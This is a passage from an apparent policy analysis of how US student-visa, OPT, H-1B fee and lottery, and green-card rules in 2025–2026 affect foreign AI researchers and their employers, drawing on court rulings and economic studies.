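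Few research doctorates require every student to work at a company, so the guidance ruled out the usual AI internship. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign (2026) had approved internships related to a student's thesis, but after the second message it stopped approving any that were not mandatory. MIT, the University of Pennsylvania and Harvard's graduate school also stopped or paused approvals, according to Financial Express' *US CPT crackdown*. Berkeley and UCLA paused some applications, according to CNA's *Trump administration restricts internships for international students* (2026), and Cornell tightened its criteria. These seven universities trained 37 per cent of the graduates in Fry and Glennon's sample.

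Students could use OPT for an internship instead, but each month of it comes out of the 12 they can normally use after graduating, according to Hindustan Times' *Cornell University tightens CPT rules for some international students*. CPT is less restrictive, but a student who spends a year or more on it full-time loses OPT at that degree level, according to ICE's *SEVP reminds US schools that CPT, OPT are not interchangeable*. Three summers of three months each would stay under that limit, but a fourth would reach it.

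On 17 November, a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended the guidance nationwide while a lawsuit by university associations continues. She found that SEVP had probably acted unlawfully by failing to acknowledge or explain its change from a position it had held since 1991. But Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) notes that the order does not oblige any university to start approving internships again. A week after the ruling, the University of California, Irvine was still reviewing it and had changed nothing, according to New University's *Courts strike down international students’ stay cap, pause CPT limits* (2026).

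SEVP warned that universities could lose their certification, and with it all their foreign students, for approving CPT improperly. A university that resumes approvals risks that penalty if the ruling is overturned, whereas if it waits, its students lose only some internships. Equally good candidates for summer 2027 internships may therefore have different chances of being allowed to come, depending on their university.

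The disruption could eventually help show whether internships themselves make students more likely to join AI companies, a question Fry and Glennon could not answer. Some universities stopped approving internships for foreign students and others may not have, while American students could still take them. If foreign students at the stricter universities later join AI companies less often, but their American classmates do not, that would suggest that the internships do have an effect.

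### A $70,000 fee for the first job

The OPT fees that DHS proposed in October would affect the move from university to a first job. A science graduate who uses the full three years of OPT needs two recommendations from the university, which would cost $70,000 and $30,000 under DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026). Using OPT for one internship during the degree would raise the total to $130,000. A student who cannot get CPT and uses OPT for an internship instead would therefore have fewer months of OPT left after graduation and owe an extra fee.

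The main comment period closed on 9 November, and comments on the related paperwork are due by 7 December. If DHS adopts the rule, the fees would start 60 days after it publishes the final version, according to Financial Express's *US announces $70,000 OPT fee; F-1 students may soon face $100,000 cost* (2026).

Universities could pass the cost on to students or employers. DHS also expects some to decline to pay for weaker candidates. According to Business Today's *Trump’s new $70,000 OPT fee could reshape US jobs path*, DHS estimates that the fees would raise $8.4 billion to $16.5 billion a year but says it cannot confidently predict how far participation would fall.

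For a frontier lab hiring a sought-after researcher, $100,000 would be a small addition to the cost. A startup or a safety nonprofit might not be able to afford it. Paying would also be a risk for employers, because the fee is tied to the university's recommendation, not to a job. According to The National Law Review's *DHS Proposes Significant New OPT Fees for F-1 Students* (2026), changing employers would not trigger a new fee. A small company could pay $70,000 and see the graduate leave for a competitor that paid nothing. Employers might respond with contracts that make workers repay the fee if they leave early, which would tie graduates to their first employer in a way OPT currently does not.

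### The four-year limit that a court vacated

Most doctoral students would have needed more than the four years allowed under the rule on fixed admission periods. DHS argued that they could ask an immigration officer for an extension, but finishing a doctorate would then have depended on a government decision partway through. Graduate students would also have needed an exception to transfer to another university mid-programme, so some might have had to choose between following an adviser to a new post and keeping their visa.

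Under the rule, many graduates would have needed an extension of stay as well as a work permit to start OPT. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) warned employers to expect late starts and interruptions. The rule would also have given graduates 30 days, instead of 60, to leave the country or change status after their course.

The Massachusetts court vacated the rule on 16 November. The judge found that DHS had not properly weighed the rule's costs against its benefits or considered making better use of the department's existing student database. He also held that the limits on academic choices conflicted with the law that created the student visa. In his view, DHS's idea of a proper course of study would rule out "extended periods of study, such as those required for Ph.D. programs" (quoted in The Rio Times, *Court Voids Four-Year Cap on Student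 Stays*, 2026). DHS can appeal, but an appeal would not bring the rule back unless a court also suspended the judgment.

### The dispute over OPT

The fee proposal follows years of argument about whether OPT should exist. Fishman (2025) argues against it in *OPT Needs to End*, written for the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. He says that Congress capped the H-1B to protect American workers and graduates, and that DHS then used OPT to get around the cap.

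The history gives him some support. In 2007 a Microsoft lobbyist asked the homeland security secretary to extend OPT from 12 months to 29, so that recruits who were not selected in the H-1B lottery could stay and try again. The department did so for science graduates the next year and cited the shortage of H-1B places as a reason. A court struck down that rule because the public had not had a chance to comment, and in 2016 the department replaced it with the current, longer extension.

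Defenders reply that the government has allowed foreign students to work after their courses since 1947, long before the H-1B cap. The courts have so far sided with them. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the 2016 rule, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The judge who vacated the four-year limit relied on that appeals ruling, which lets DHS set conditions on students' stays if the conditions reasonably relate to the visa's purpose, according to the National Law Review (2026).

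Under these rulings, DHS may offer OPT but doesn't have to. Congress never wrote the programme into law, so the government can try to end it by issuing a new rule, as Fishman urges. DHS has been planning a broader rule on practical training, separate from the fees, and a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would abolish OPT, according to Hindustan Times' *US to end Optional Practical Training (OPT) program?*.

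Fishman objects on economic grounds that OPT makes foreign graduates cheaper to hire than Americans. Employers generally do not have to pay them the going wage for the occupation, as they do for H-1B workers, and most OPT jobs are exempt from Social Security and Medicare taxes. The tax advantage is real, but the wage point is weaker for science graduates, because employers must make commitments about pay and working conditions during the two-year extension. Fishman's pay figures are for H-1B workers. New H-1B workers in computing earned an average of $99,000 in 2023, 25 per cent less than the average software developer, but the developer average includes people with decades of experience. They earned 13 per cent less than new master's graduates in computing.

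Clemens and colleagues argue that the United States would lose much more than it gained by restricting the route. They estimate that a lasting one-third fall in the number of foreign science graduates entering the workforce would leave the country with 11 per cent fewer doctoral-level scientists and engineers. After a decade, national income would be $240 billion to $481 billion a year lower. The result depends heavily on their judgement that neither Americans nor people trained abroad would fill most of the gap. Two of the three researchers work at the Institute for Progress, which campaigns for more skilled immigration.

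Neither side measures what happens to American AI graduates. In Fry and Glennon's sample, Americans were half as likely as Indian and Chinese graduates to start at a top AI employer. They had also been less interested in industry before their doctorates, and 43 per cent of them went into academia, so the gap may reflect their preferences rather than foreigners taking jobs they wanted. Frontier labs are also unlikely to be seeking cheap labour, because they pay leading researchers far more than a payroll-tax exemption could save. The cheap-labour argument is stronger for ordinary computing jobs, which account for many more OPT workers than AI research does.

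## The H-1B quota and the six-figure fees

Graduates who want to stay at a company after OPT usually have to enter the H-1B lottery. Until 2026 the government chose the winners purely by chance. It now gives better odds to jobs that pay well for their occupation and area, and it has tried twice to charge employers about $100,000 for a new worker. Both changes are harder on startups than on frontier labs.

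### From registration to visa

Each March, employers register the workers they want to sponsor with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides visa petitions. Registration costs $215 per worker, according to Mondaq's *New H1B Visa Fee Proposal* (2026). If there are more registrations than places, USCIS holds a draw, and employers can then file a petition, the full application for the visa, only for the workers selected. The March 2026 draw was for fiscal year 2027, which began that October.

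USCIS selects more people than there are places, because some employers never file and some petitions fail. For fiscal 2026 it selected 120,141 registrations to fill 85,000 places. Workers with advanced US degrees, including most AI researchers who come through the student route, first compete with everyone else for the 65,000 ordinary places. Those not selected then compete among themselves for the other 20,000.

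The old lottery gave every registration the same chance, so people could improve their odds by getting several employers to register them. For fiscal 2024, 408,891 of the 758,994 eligible registrations were for people with more than one registration, according to WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*. In February 2024, DHS began counting each person once, however many employers registered them. Eligible registrations fell to 470,342 for fiscal 2025 and 343,981 for fiscal 2026. The selection rate rose from about 29 per cent for fiscal 2025 to about 35 per cent for fiscal 2026, according to JD Supra's *H-1B Registration Numbers for FY 2026 H-1B Cap Reveal an Increase*.

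The H-1B lottery for fiscal 2027 was the first to take pay into account. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a worker's number of entries depends on the highest official wage level the offered salary reaches, from one entry at Level I to four at Level IV. If several employers register the same person, the lowest of their wage levels counts, according to Employment Law Worldview. USCIS can reject a petition if the employer inflated the wage level to improve the odds.

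### The odds at each wage level

Let q be the chance that any one entry wins, and w the number of entries a worker has. All of the entries lose with probability (1 − q)^w, so the worker's chance of selection is approximately

p = 1 − (1 − q)^w

Over n yearly attempts at the same wage level and odds, the chance of being selected at least once is 1 − (1 − q)^(wn). The table uses q = 0.2.

| Wage level | Entries | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
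|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 20% | 36% | 49% |
| II | 2 | 36% | 59% | 74% |
| III | 3 | 49% | 74% | 87% |
| IV | 4 | 59% | 83% | 93% |

Four entries give a person about three times the chance of one entry, not four times, because each person can win only once. The formula is approximate because USCIS draws entries until it has selected enough people, so each entry's chance depends on how many entries everyone else has.

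Repeated attempts greatly improve the odds for people at the bottom of the scale. A Level I graduate whose OPT lasts for three draws has a 49 per cent chance overall, the same as a Level III worker in a single draw. A researcher abroad can also try every year but usually cannot work for the American company in the meantime, and few employers will hold a job open for three years.

The odds were better than these in the first weighted draw. Registrations fell by 38.5 per cent, from 343,981 to 211,600. If USCIS again selected about 120,000 people, the average chance was around 57 per cent. *H-1B Work Visa Trends* (2026), by Boundless, a company that sells immigration services, reports selection rates of 40 per cent for Level I and 68 per cent for Level III. With q = 0.4, the formula would give Level III workers a 78 per cent chance. Boundless combined national data with its own clients' results,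 so its rates may not be representative, but they suggest that weighting gave higher-paid workers a substantial advantage.

Even the 40 per cent chance of selection at Level I is higher than the 35 per cent everyone had in the last unweighted lottery, so entry-level workers whose employers still registered them may have done better than a year earlier. The new system may do more harm before the draw, if employers stop registering these workers. Sneha Puri, an economist at the Indeed Hiring Lab, told Business Insider that companies may be less willing to sponsor new graduates if they think the odds are poor, as Business Today reports.

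Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached* reports that only 17.7 per cent of the selected registrations were at Level I, and that 71.5 per cent of the selected workers had advanced US degrees, up from 57 per cent the year before. USCIS called the figures "a clear sign" that the days of mass, low-wage registrations were over, the Miami Herald reported. The weighting coincided that year with a $100,000 charge on workers hired from abroad, and an immigration lawyer told Business Insider that some employers had stayed out of the draw until the rules settled. The published totals are not enough to separate the effects of the weighting, the charge and these employers' absence.

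### Why a high salary can bring a low wage level

The four wage levels compare a salary with what others earn in the same occupation and area. Level I currently starts at the 17th percentile of local pay for the occupation, Level II at the 34th, Level III at the 50th and Level IV at the 67th. A salary at the 60th percentile is Level III and gets three lottery entries, whether it is $90,000 in a cheap city or $200,000 in an expensive one.

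Weighting the H-1B lottery by wage level can work against AI researchers. Those in the San Francisco area compete with the pay of some of the richest companies in the world, so a salary that would be Level IV in most of the country may be only Level I or II there. An accountant paid half as much could have twice as many entries. Startups that pay partly in shares face a further difficulty, because the level depends on the wage they offer. Opponents of the rule raised this problem in their comments to DHS, which adopted the rule without changing its text.

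In March 2026 the Department of Labor proposed raising the thresholds for the four levels to the 34th, 52nd, 70th and 88th percentiles, and a final version went to the White House for review in November, according to Hindustan Times' *H-1B, green card applicants may face potential wage hikes* (2026). If the final rule keeps those numbers, a salary at the 60th percentile would fall from Level III to Level II and lose one of its three entries. With q = 0.2, its chance of selection would drop from 49 to 36 per cent, though the real loss would probably be smaller because many competitors would lose entries too. A job paying below the 34th percentile would generally not qualify for an H-1B. The rule could take effect before the spring 2027 draw.

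The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, wants to rank applicants by wage instead of drawing lots. EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that about a thousand people who received H-1Bs in fiscal 2024, or 1.1 per cent of approvals, worked in AI. Their average wage was $150,000, and nearly four in five had studied at American universities. Under a wage ranking, 3,330 AI workers would have received H-1Bs, and their average wage would have been $169,000.

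To get that result, EIG assumed that the winners of a random lottery resembled the whole pool of applicants. It sampled repeatedly from the winners to rebuild the pool, ranked the pool by wage, and averaged the results of 200 simulations. The simulation does not allow for changes in behaviour, but employers who knew what salary would secure a visa might raise offers to reach it, in banking as much as in AI. In addition, more than half of the registrations in the 2024 pool were for people who had been registered more than once. If many of those registrations were for lower-paid jobs, the rule that gives each person only one chance in the lottery may already have produced part of the gain.

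EIG's count of a thousand AI workers is probably low. It includes only people with an AI job title and people in technical jobs at small AI companies, so it would miss a Google engineer who trains models under the title "software engineer". It also leaves out university researchers. Arnold and colleagues' 2019 estimate, which counted anyone with significant AI skills, was several thousand a year.

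### The $100,000 payment for workers abroad

On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation that barred new H-1B workers from entering the country unless their employer paid $100,000. The government applied the fee to workers outside the United States, but not to people already in the country who changed from another status, such as a student visa. A frontier lab could therefore hire a new Stanford graduate without paying the fee, but had to pay it to hire a new graduate of Oxford or Tsinghua from abroad. Universities also had to pay for workers from abroad, even though they are exempt from the cap.

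The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites DHS figures showing that petitions for workers abroad fell by 91 per cent while the charge was in force. DHS called this a short-term shock, though the decline grew from 81 per cent in the first full month to more than 97 per cent in the last. But employers could avoid this charge by hiring someone already in the country, or by waiting to see whether the courts would strike it down, so they would probably respond less strongly to a charge without those options.

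A federal judge in Boston, Leo Sorokin, struck down the payment in June 2026 in a case brought by 20 states, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). He found that the administration had exceeded its authority. The government appealed and asked to keep collecting the money during the appeal. The appeals court refused in July because the government had not shown that it was likely to win, according to Mehta's *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026).

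The proclamation was due to expire in September 2026, but Trump extended it to 21 September 2027 despite the ruling. Twelve days later, a judge in California also blocked the payment, this time because the agencies had not consulted the public before imposing it, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump’s $100,000 H-1B fee blocked again* reports that a separate lawsuit by the US Chamber of Commerce is before an appeals court in Washington.

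As of 4 December 2026, employers did not have to make the six-figure payment, according to Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm's *FY 2028 H-1B Cap Season* (2026). USCIS has said DHS intends to collect the payment if the courts allow it again, so hiring from abroad still carries a financial risk.

### The $103,265 fee on petitions under the cap

DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), proposed in August, would add $103,265 to the cost of every petition under the annual cap. DHS based the proposal on its power to set fees, not on the president's power to restrict entry. Public comments closed on 24 September, and DHS has not issued a final rule.

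| | $100,000 payment | $103,265 fee |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Presidential proclamation | DHS regulation |
| Workers covered | New H-1B workers outside the United States | All new workers under the cap, including graduates already in the country |
| Universities and other cap-exempt employers | Covered | Exempt |
| Status in December 2026 | Blocked; appeals continue | Proposed; not in force |

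The second fee would matter more to AI companies because it would cover foreign graduates of American universities, their main source of new foreign researchers. It would come on top of the fees DHS has proposed for OPT. Employers would owe it only when they filed a petition for a worker selected in the lottery. If USCIS then rejected the petition, they would have no special right to a refund, according to Mondaq.

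Once USCIS has counted a worker against the cap, another company can usually hire them for the ordinary filing costs, as National Law Review's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026) explains. The proposed OPT fees would also let a competitor recruit a worker without paying again. However, a company hiring a researcher from a university would usually have to pay the full H-1B fee.

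The legal dispute is about what the fee would pay for. DHS expects it to raise about $8.8 billion a year ($103,265 from each of 85,000 petitions). Congress allows DHS to charge for "adjudication and naturalization services", including those it provides free to others. According to IFP, 64 per cent of the revenue would go to agencies other than USCIS, including almost $3 billion for the immigration courts. IFP argues that most of this work falls outside the law's wording and that the charge would amount to a tax, which only Congress can impose. DHS says the same law lets it recover the wider costs of the legal immigration system, but the courts have not yet ruled on that reading.

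### Who could still afford an H-1B worker

For most cap-subject petitions by employers with more than 25 full-time staff, filing fees would rise from $3,595 to $106,860. The burden depends on how much the worker earns and how long they stay. The next table compares the added $103,265 with the $150,000 average wage in EIG's study and with $1 million, an illustrative figure for a senior researcher's salary and shares at a frontier lab.

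| Time with the employer | Fee as share of pay at $150,000 a year | Fee as share of pay at $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% | 10% |
| 3 years | 23% | 3% |
| 6 years | 11% | 2% |

The fee would be smaller than many annual bonuses for a researcher earning $1 million a year. Raghu Shivakumar, a recruiter, told Business Insider that the earlier $100,000 payment was "a rounding error" for top AI firms compared with the cost of failing to hire the right researcher. A well-funded startup might pay the fee for a founding scientist but not for five junior engineers. For a safety nonprofit subject to the cap, the fee could equal most of a year's salary.

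Frontier labs might even benefit from the fee. If it discouraged enough other employers, there would be no need for a draw, and a lab willing to pay could be almost certain of getting a place. Labs currently pay far less but can lose a researcher in the draw. IFP calculates that employers were seriously seeking about 243,000 places in fiscal 2026, after allowing for registrations that would not have led to a visa. Demand would have to fall by more than 65 per cent from that level to leave places unfilled.

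DHS assumes employers will fill all 85,000 places. It relies on a paper by the economist George Borjas, who found that H-1B workers earned 16 per cent less than comparable Americans and used that gap to estimate what employers would pay for a visa. Adam Ozimek and Jiaxin He corrected what they considered errors in his data and found a gap of 5 per cent. Michael Clemens, who co-wrote *Brain Freeze*, made further corrections and found that H-1B workers earned 6 per cent more. IFP put each figure into Borjas's model and compared the results with other evidence.

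| Basis of the estimate | Fall in demand at about $100,000 | Fall in visas under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Borjas: H-1B workers earn 16% less | 63% | None |
| Ozimek and He: 5% less | About 70% | 13% |
| Clemens: 6% more | 78% | 38% |
| IFP's survey of H-1B employers | 77.5% | 36% |
| Petitions under the $100,000 payment | 91% | 75% |

Pay gaps affect these estimates because an employer that underpays a worker can recover the fee from the savings. Suppose a comparable American earns $150,000. Paying an H-1B worker 16 per cent less saves $144,000 over six years, which more than covers the fee. A gap of 5 per cent saves only $45,000. If H-1B workers earn more than comparable Americans, the employer saves nothing on wages and has to want that particular person enough to pay the fee. Employers that underpay their foreign workers most would therefore recover the fee most easily, even though DHS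 says it would indirectly protect American wages.

DHS also tried to measure directly how employers respond to fees, but IFP points out a basic error. The agency compared the number of petitions each company filed with the total fees it paid. A company that files 100 petitions pays roughly 100 times as much as a company that files one, however sensitive it is to price, so the comparison shows almost nothing about how fees affect demand. IFP surveyed companies that had good reason to predict a large fall in demand, but its criticism of DHS's calculation does not depend on that survey. Even Borjas's model predicts that demand would fall by almost two-thirds.

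### How AI companies have responded

Between the second quarters of fiscal 2025 and 2026, certified H-1B applications rose to 59 at Anthropic and 63 at OpenAI, but fell at most large technology companies, including Google. Business Today reports more figures from the same Business Insider analysis. Applications fell by 30 per cent at Amazon, 20 per cent at Microsoft and 3 per cent at Meta, but rose from 641 to 765 at Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use.

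Before filing an H-1B petition, an employer must send the Department of Labor a labour condition application, in which it promises to pay at least the required wage. Certification means only that the department has accepted the form. It doesn't mean that anyone has received a visa or been hired, and some certified applications never lead to a petition. One application can cover several workers, and employers also need one to extend a current employee's visa or take over a worker from another sponsor. Anthropic's 59 certified applications could therefore represent more or fewer than 59 people, some of whom may already have worked there.

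The $100,000 payment was in force throughout the second quarter of fiscal year 2026 (January to March), so it evidently did not stop the labs from planning to use H-1Bs. But the labs were also growing fast, and an application for someone already in the country did not normally incur the payment. The percentages also exaggerate the labs' importance, since Nvidia's increase of 124 applications was larger than Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined. Layoffs in some teams at Google may explain its decline better than the visa rules do.

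Layoffs could soon affect sponsorship more directly. On 18 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to consider whether an H-1B employer had laid off American workers in similar jobs in the previous year, or planned to. The Department of Labor must also review applications it has already received, according to *Recent Administration Policies Will Undermine the H-1B Visa Program* (2026), an explainer from the immigration advocacy group Forum Together. Garfinkel Immigration Law Firm notes that the order did not create new standards for deciding petitions. If agencies apply it strictly, large companies that are cutting staff on some teams while hiring AI researchers for others would face more risk than labs that are only growing.

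### Do H-1B workers displace Americans?

The administration justified these changes by arguing that companies use H-1B workers to replace Americans at lower pay. Employers reply that foreign specialists help companies grow and so create jobs for Americans. Wage comparisons cannot settle this, partly because the results depend heavily on which workers count as comparable. Even a correct comparison would not show whether the company would have hired an American instead.

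The old lottery offers a better test because luck decided which companies won, so later differences between winners and losers are likely to be effects of the visas. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (2022), by Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen, links companies in the lotteries for fiscal years 2006 and 2007 to tax and patent records. At that time USCIS accepted petitions in order of arrival and drew lots only among those that came in on the day the cap was reached.

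"The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms" found that winning an extra visa in the H-1B lottery increased a company's total employment only moderately at most. The H-1B workers had largely taken the place of other workers the company would have employed. There was some evidence that average pay fell and profits rose, and no sign that winners obtained more patents. This supports the claim that H-1B workers displace Americans, although a company that lost the lottery might have filled the job with a foreigner on another visa.

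Parag Mahajan, Nicolas Morales, Kevin Shih and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (2024). They studied the first large H-1B lottery, in 2007, using census records that link employees to employers. Companies that won more visas hired more college-educated immigrants, grew larger and were more likely to survive. On average they did not employ fewer college-educated Americans, although the effects varied between groups of existing staff. The gains were greatest at small, highly productive companies with many skilled workers.

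In *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022), Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner found that startups also benefited from winning visas in the H-1B lottery. Startups that won a larger share of the visas they applied for were more likely to attract further investment and to be bought or listed on a stock exchange, and they obtained more patents.

The studies disagree partly because they looked at different companies. Doran and colleagues studied companies whose petitions arrived on the last possible day, while the 2007 lottery included far more employers. A large company that fails to win a visa for a routine programming job can usually find another programmer, so winning changes little except who gets the job, but a startup that loses its only specialist may have to abandon a product. Mahajan and colleagues seem to give better evidence on whether college-educated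 Americans lose jobs at the companies that win, because their data distinguish Americans from immigrants. None of the three studies can show the effect on the whole economy, since an American whom one company doesn't hire may find work at another.

Agostina Brinatti, one of Mahajan's co-authors, studied how the stricter H-1B policy that began in 2017 affected the wider economy. According to the Hoover Institution's summary of her results, American computer scientists' wages rose modestly, but employment across the economy fell as companies struggled to find specialists and faced new competition from Canadian firms that had hired some of them. This evidence supports both the critics' claim that the H-1B holds down pay for some Americans in the same occupation and employers' claim that restricting it reduces employment among other Americans.

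These studies cover skilled workers in general, and the lotteries predate modern AI companies. Frontier labs look more like the productive, specialist employers that gained most in the 2007 lottery than like companies filling routine computing jobs. A lab hiring a researcher for their work on a rare problem may have no American alternative. The claim that visa holders displace Americans is more plausible for the labs' less specialised jobs, such as ordinary software engineering, which many Americans could do.

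## Waiting for a green card while tied to an employer

On 25 April 2025 Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI, learned that the US government had refused her a green card. She had to leave after 12 years in the country. Her colleague Noam Brown called her one of the best AI researchers he had worked with and warned that the US was risking its lead in AI by turning such people away, according to Aaj TV's *Canadian OpenAI researcher denied US green card, says scientist* (2025). Chen planned to keep working for OpenAI from Vancouver.

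The most likely cause of the refusal was a filing error, though no official explanation is public. Newsmax (2025) reported that Chen had applied before she joined OpenAI, and Brown later wrote that there may have been a paperwork problem in a filing about two years old. Early coverage had attributed the refusal to the Trump administration's new immigration policies. Chen hoped to return later in 2025, but there seems to be no public account of whether she did.

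Many more researchers are waiting for a green card than have been refused one. An H-1B ordinarily lasts six years, and people born in India or China often wait longer than that for a green card.

### The queue

Most workers sponsored by an employer go through three steps to get a green card. The first is PERM, the labour-market test. The Department of Labor sets a minimum wage for the job, and the employer advertises it for 60 days. If no qualified American applies, the employer asks the department to certify the job, as The Straits Times' *Why Trump is targeting green card path used by Microsoft* (2026) explains. Second, the employer petitions USCIS to confirm that the worker meets the job's requirements and that the company can pay the wage. Finally, the worker applies for the green card, either at a consulate abroad or from within the United States through adjustment of status. In 2024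 the first step took 18 months to two years and the second took between 15 days and over a year, according to Mondaq's *USCIS Confirms The Filing Procedure For I-140 Petitions*.

PERM is slow, but few applications are denied. In fiscal 2025 the Labor Department approved about 138,000 and denied 3,400. At the end of March 2026 it had 147,884 applications waiting, according to its *PERM Selected Statistics FY2026 Q2* (2026). It had processed about 60,000 in the previous six months, and at that pace it would take about 15 months to clear the backlog.

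The date the employer files for PERM becomes the worker's priority date, which sets their place in the queue for the last step. How long that step takes depends mainly on country of birth. The 7 per cent limit allows each country about 9,800 employment green cards a year, including those for spouses and children. If every worker brought one relative, 9,800 green cards would cover 4,900 workers. Unused places from other countries can go to the longest queues, but there are too few to meet demand from India and China.

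The State Department publishes a monthly *Visa Bulletin* listing the priority dates it has reached. In EB-2, the category for people with advanced degrees, it had reached April 2013 for Indian applicants, April 2021 for Chinese applicants and December 2023 for most others in October 2025. In EB-1, which covers people of extraordinary ability and outstanding researchers, it had reached early 2022 for Indian applicants and late 2022 for Chinese applicants, and most others had no wait. People at the front of each queue had been waiting since those dates, and someone who joins a growing queue today will wait longer.

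An Indian AI researcher who qualifies for EB-1 could save many years of waiting. EB-1 also avoids PERM. So does the national interest waiver, an exemption within EB-2 for people whose work is of national importance. Researchers can apply for the waiver, or for EB-1 as people of extraordinary ability, without an employer's sponsorship. But the waiver doesn't shorten the EB-2 queue, so an Indian researcher who gets one still waits behind people who joined it in 2013.

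### When a worker can change jobs

A worker who changes jobs may have to start the green card process again. How much progress they lose depends on the stage they have reached, according to Legal 500's *Suspension Of PERM Labour Certification For Select Employers* (2026) and National Law Review's *DOL PERM Suspension*.

| Stage reached | If the worker changes employer | H-1B time beyond six years |
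|---|---|---|
| No PERM application | There is no place in the queue to lose | None |
| PERM application pending | The worker loses the place in the queue | One year at a time, once 365 days have passed since filing |
| Petition approved, green card not yet available | The worker usually keeps the place, but a new employer that uses PERM must repeat both steps | Three years at a time |
| Final application pending for 180 days | The worker can take a similar job without repeating PERM | Still possible, though the application brings its own work permit |

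Indians and Chinese can spend years at the stage in the third row, because they usually cannot file the final application until their priority date is nearly current. They can change employers, but only if the new one is willing to go through PERM for someone who may not get a green card for another decade. Legal 500 expects relatively few Indians to reach the stage in the fourth row, when changing employers is easiest.

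Sponsorship is a cheap way for an employer to keep people, because the legal fees are small compared with a researcher's salary and the worker gets the full benefit only by staying. An employer can also gain by filing late, since the worker stays dependent for longer, but it risks losing that person to a competitor that offers to file at once. OpenAI has advertised for a specialist in this area, a *Global Mobility Manager, Strategic Initiatives*, whose duties include "U.S. permanent residence strategy."

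The O-1 can help someone whose H-1B years are running out, because it has no six-year limit. Bloomberg Government's *Immigrant Visa Pause Tests Employers, but Some Doors Remain Open* recommends that employers check which of their H-1B staff might qualify. But switching ties workers more closely to their employer, since an O-1 holder, unlike an H-1B holder, has to wait for approval before starting a new job.

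### What the tie could do to pay

If workers rarely leave when their pay falls, an employer can pay them less than their work is worth. Economists call this monopsony power.

Suppose that a company pays everyone in the same job a wage w, and let ε be the percentage by which its workforce shrinks when it cuts that wage by 1 per cent. With ε = 4, a 1 per cent cut eventually costs the company 4 per cent of its workers. The same holds in reverse: to employ one more person, the company has to raise the wage slightly, and it has to pay the increase to everyone. One more worker therefore costs w(1 + 1/ε), which is more than w. The company goes on hiring until this cost equals the marginal revenue product (MRP), meaning the revenue that one more worker brings in. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

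w = MRP × ε/(1 + ε)

With ε = 4, workers receive 80 per cent of the value of their work, so someone who brings in $300,000 a year would earn $240,000. With ε = 2, they receive 67 per cent, and the same person would earn $200,000. Being tied to an employer makes it harder to leave, which lowers ε and the wage.

The model fits famous AI researchers badly. It assumes one wage for everyone in a job, but a lab can raise a single researcher's pay to match an offer from Meta. Meta has immigration lawyers and can usually take over an H-1B for the ordinary filing costs, so ε for such a researcher might be 20 or more, and the formula would then give at least 95 per cent. The model is more convincing for an engineer with a pending PERM application whose other offers come from startups that have never sponsored anyone. Being tied to an employer may still make well-paid researchers slower to join a nonprofit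 or a friend's startup, or to object to the employer's decisions.

### Studies of mobility and green cards

The research on this covers skilled workers in general, and in one case mostly manual workers, not AI researchers. In *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (2019), Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used a large government survey of college graduates and found that people on temporary work visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans. But visa holders were unusually likely to change jobs just after getting a green card, and from that spike Hunt and Xie estimated that waiting for one had cut mobility by about 20 per cent. The reasons people gave for changing jobs suggested that they had made only a small professional sacrifice for the green card.

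The first result does not rule out an effect of the tie. People who have already moved across the world for work may be more willing than most to move again, so merely matching the American rate could mean that something was holding them back.

If waiting for a green card lowers ε in the wage model by the same 20 per cent, from 4 to 3.2, the worker's share falls from 80 to 76 per cent, which means about 5 per cent less pay. This is only a rough illustration, because how often people change jobs is not the same as how strongly they respond to pay.

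Direct estimates of pay support this. Xuening Wang's *US Permanent Residency, Job Mobility, and Earnings* (2021) links permanent residence to greater mobility and higher earnings. In *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card* (2012), Sankar Mukhopadhyay and David Oxborrow used data from a 2003 survey to compare changes in immigrants' pay with changes in similar workers' pay. They estimated that a green card raised the pay of employer-sponsored immigrants by about $11,860 a year. Some of that gain may come from promotions rather than moves to new employers. A big change of duties can force an employer to repeat PERM, so some companies delay promotions until the green card arrives.

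The wait also affects whether people stay in the country. In *The Impact of Permanent Residency Delays for STEM PhDs* (2020), Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie studied people with US science and engineering doctorates before and after the country limits began to delay Chinese and Indian applicants. Each year of delay was associated with a fall of 2.4 percentage points in the share of Chinese graduates who stayed. Among Indians who faced delays of at least five and a half years, the share was 8.9 points lower. Kahn and MacGarvie also found that the rapid improvement of science in China drew people home in those years, so the two causes are hard to separate.

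A green card queue can therefore help an employer keep its staff while the country loses some of its graduates. Loosening the tie would not necessarily make employers lose staff. The best evidence comes from the United Arab Emirates, where most private-sector workers are migrants. Before 2011, a migrant whose contract had ended generally needed the old employer's permission to join a new one and otherwise had to leave the country for a time. In January 2011 the government dropped the permission requirement for workers whose contracts had expired.

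*Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), by Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, uses payroll records to compare workers whose contracts expired after the reform with workers whose contracts expired before it. The reform raised existing workers' earnings by roughly 10 per cent. More workers moved to other employers, but companies still kept more of their staff because far fewer workers left the country. Employers wanted fewer new recruits and paid them less, presumably because a worker who could leave was less profitable to bring in.

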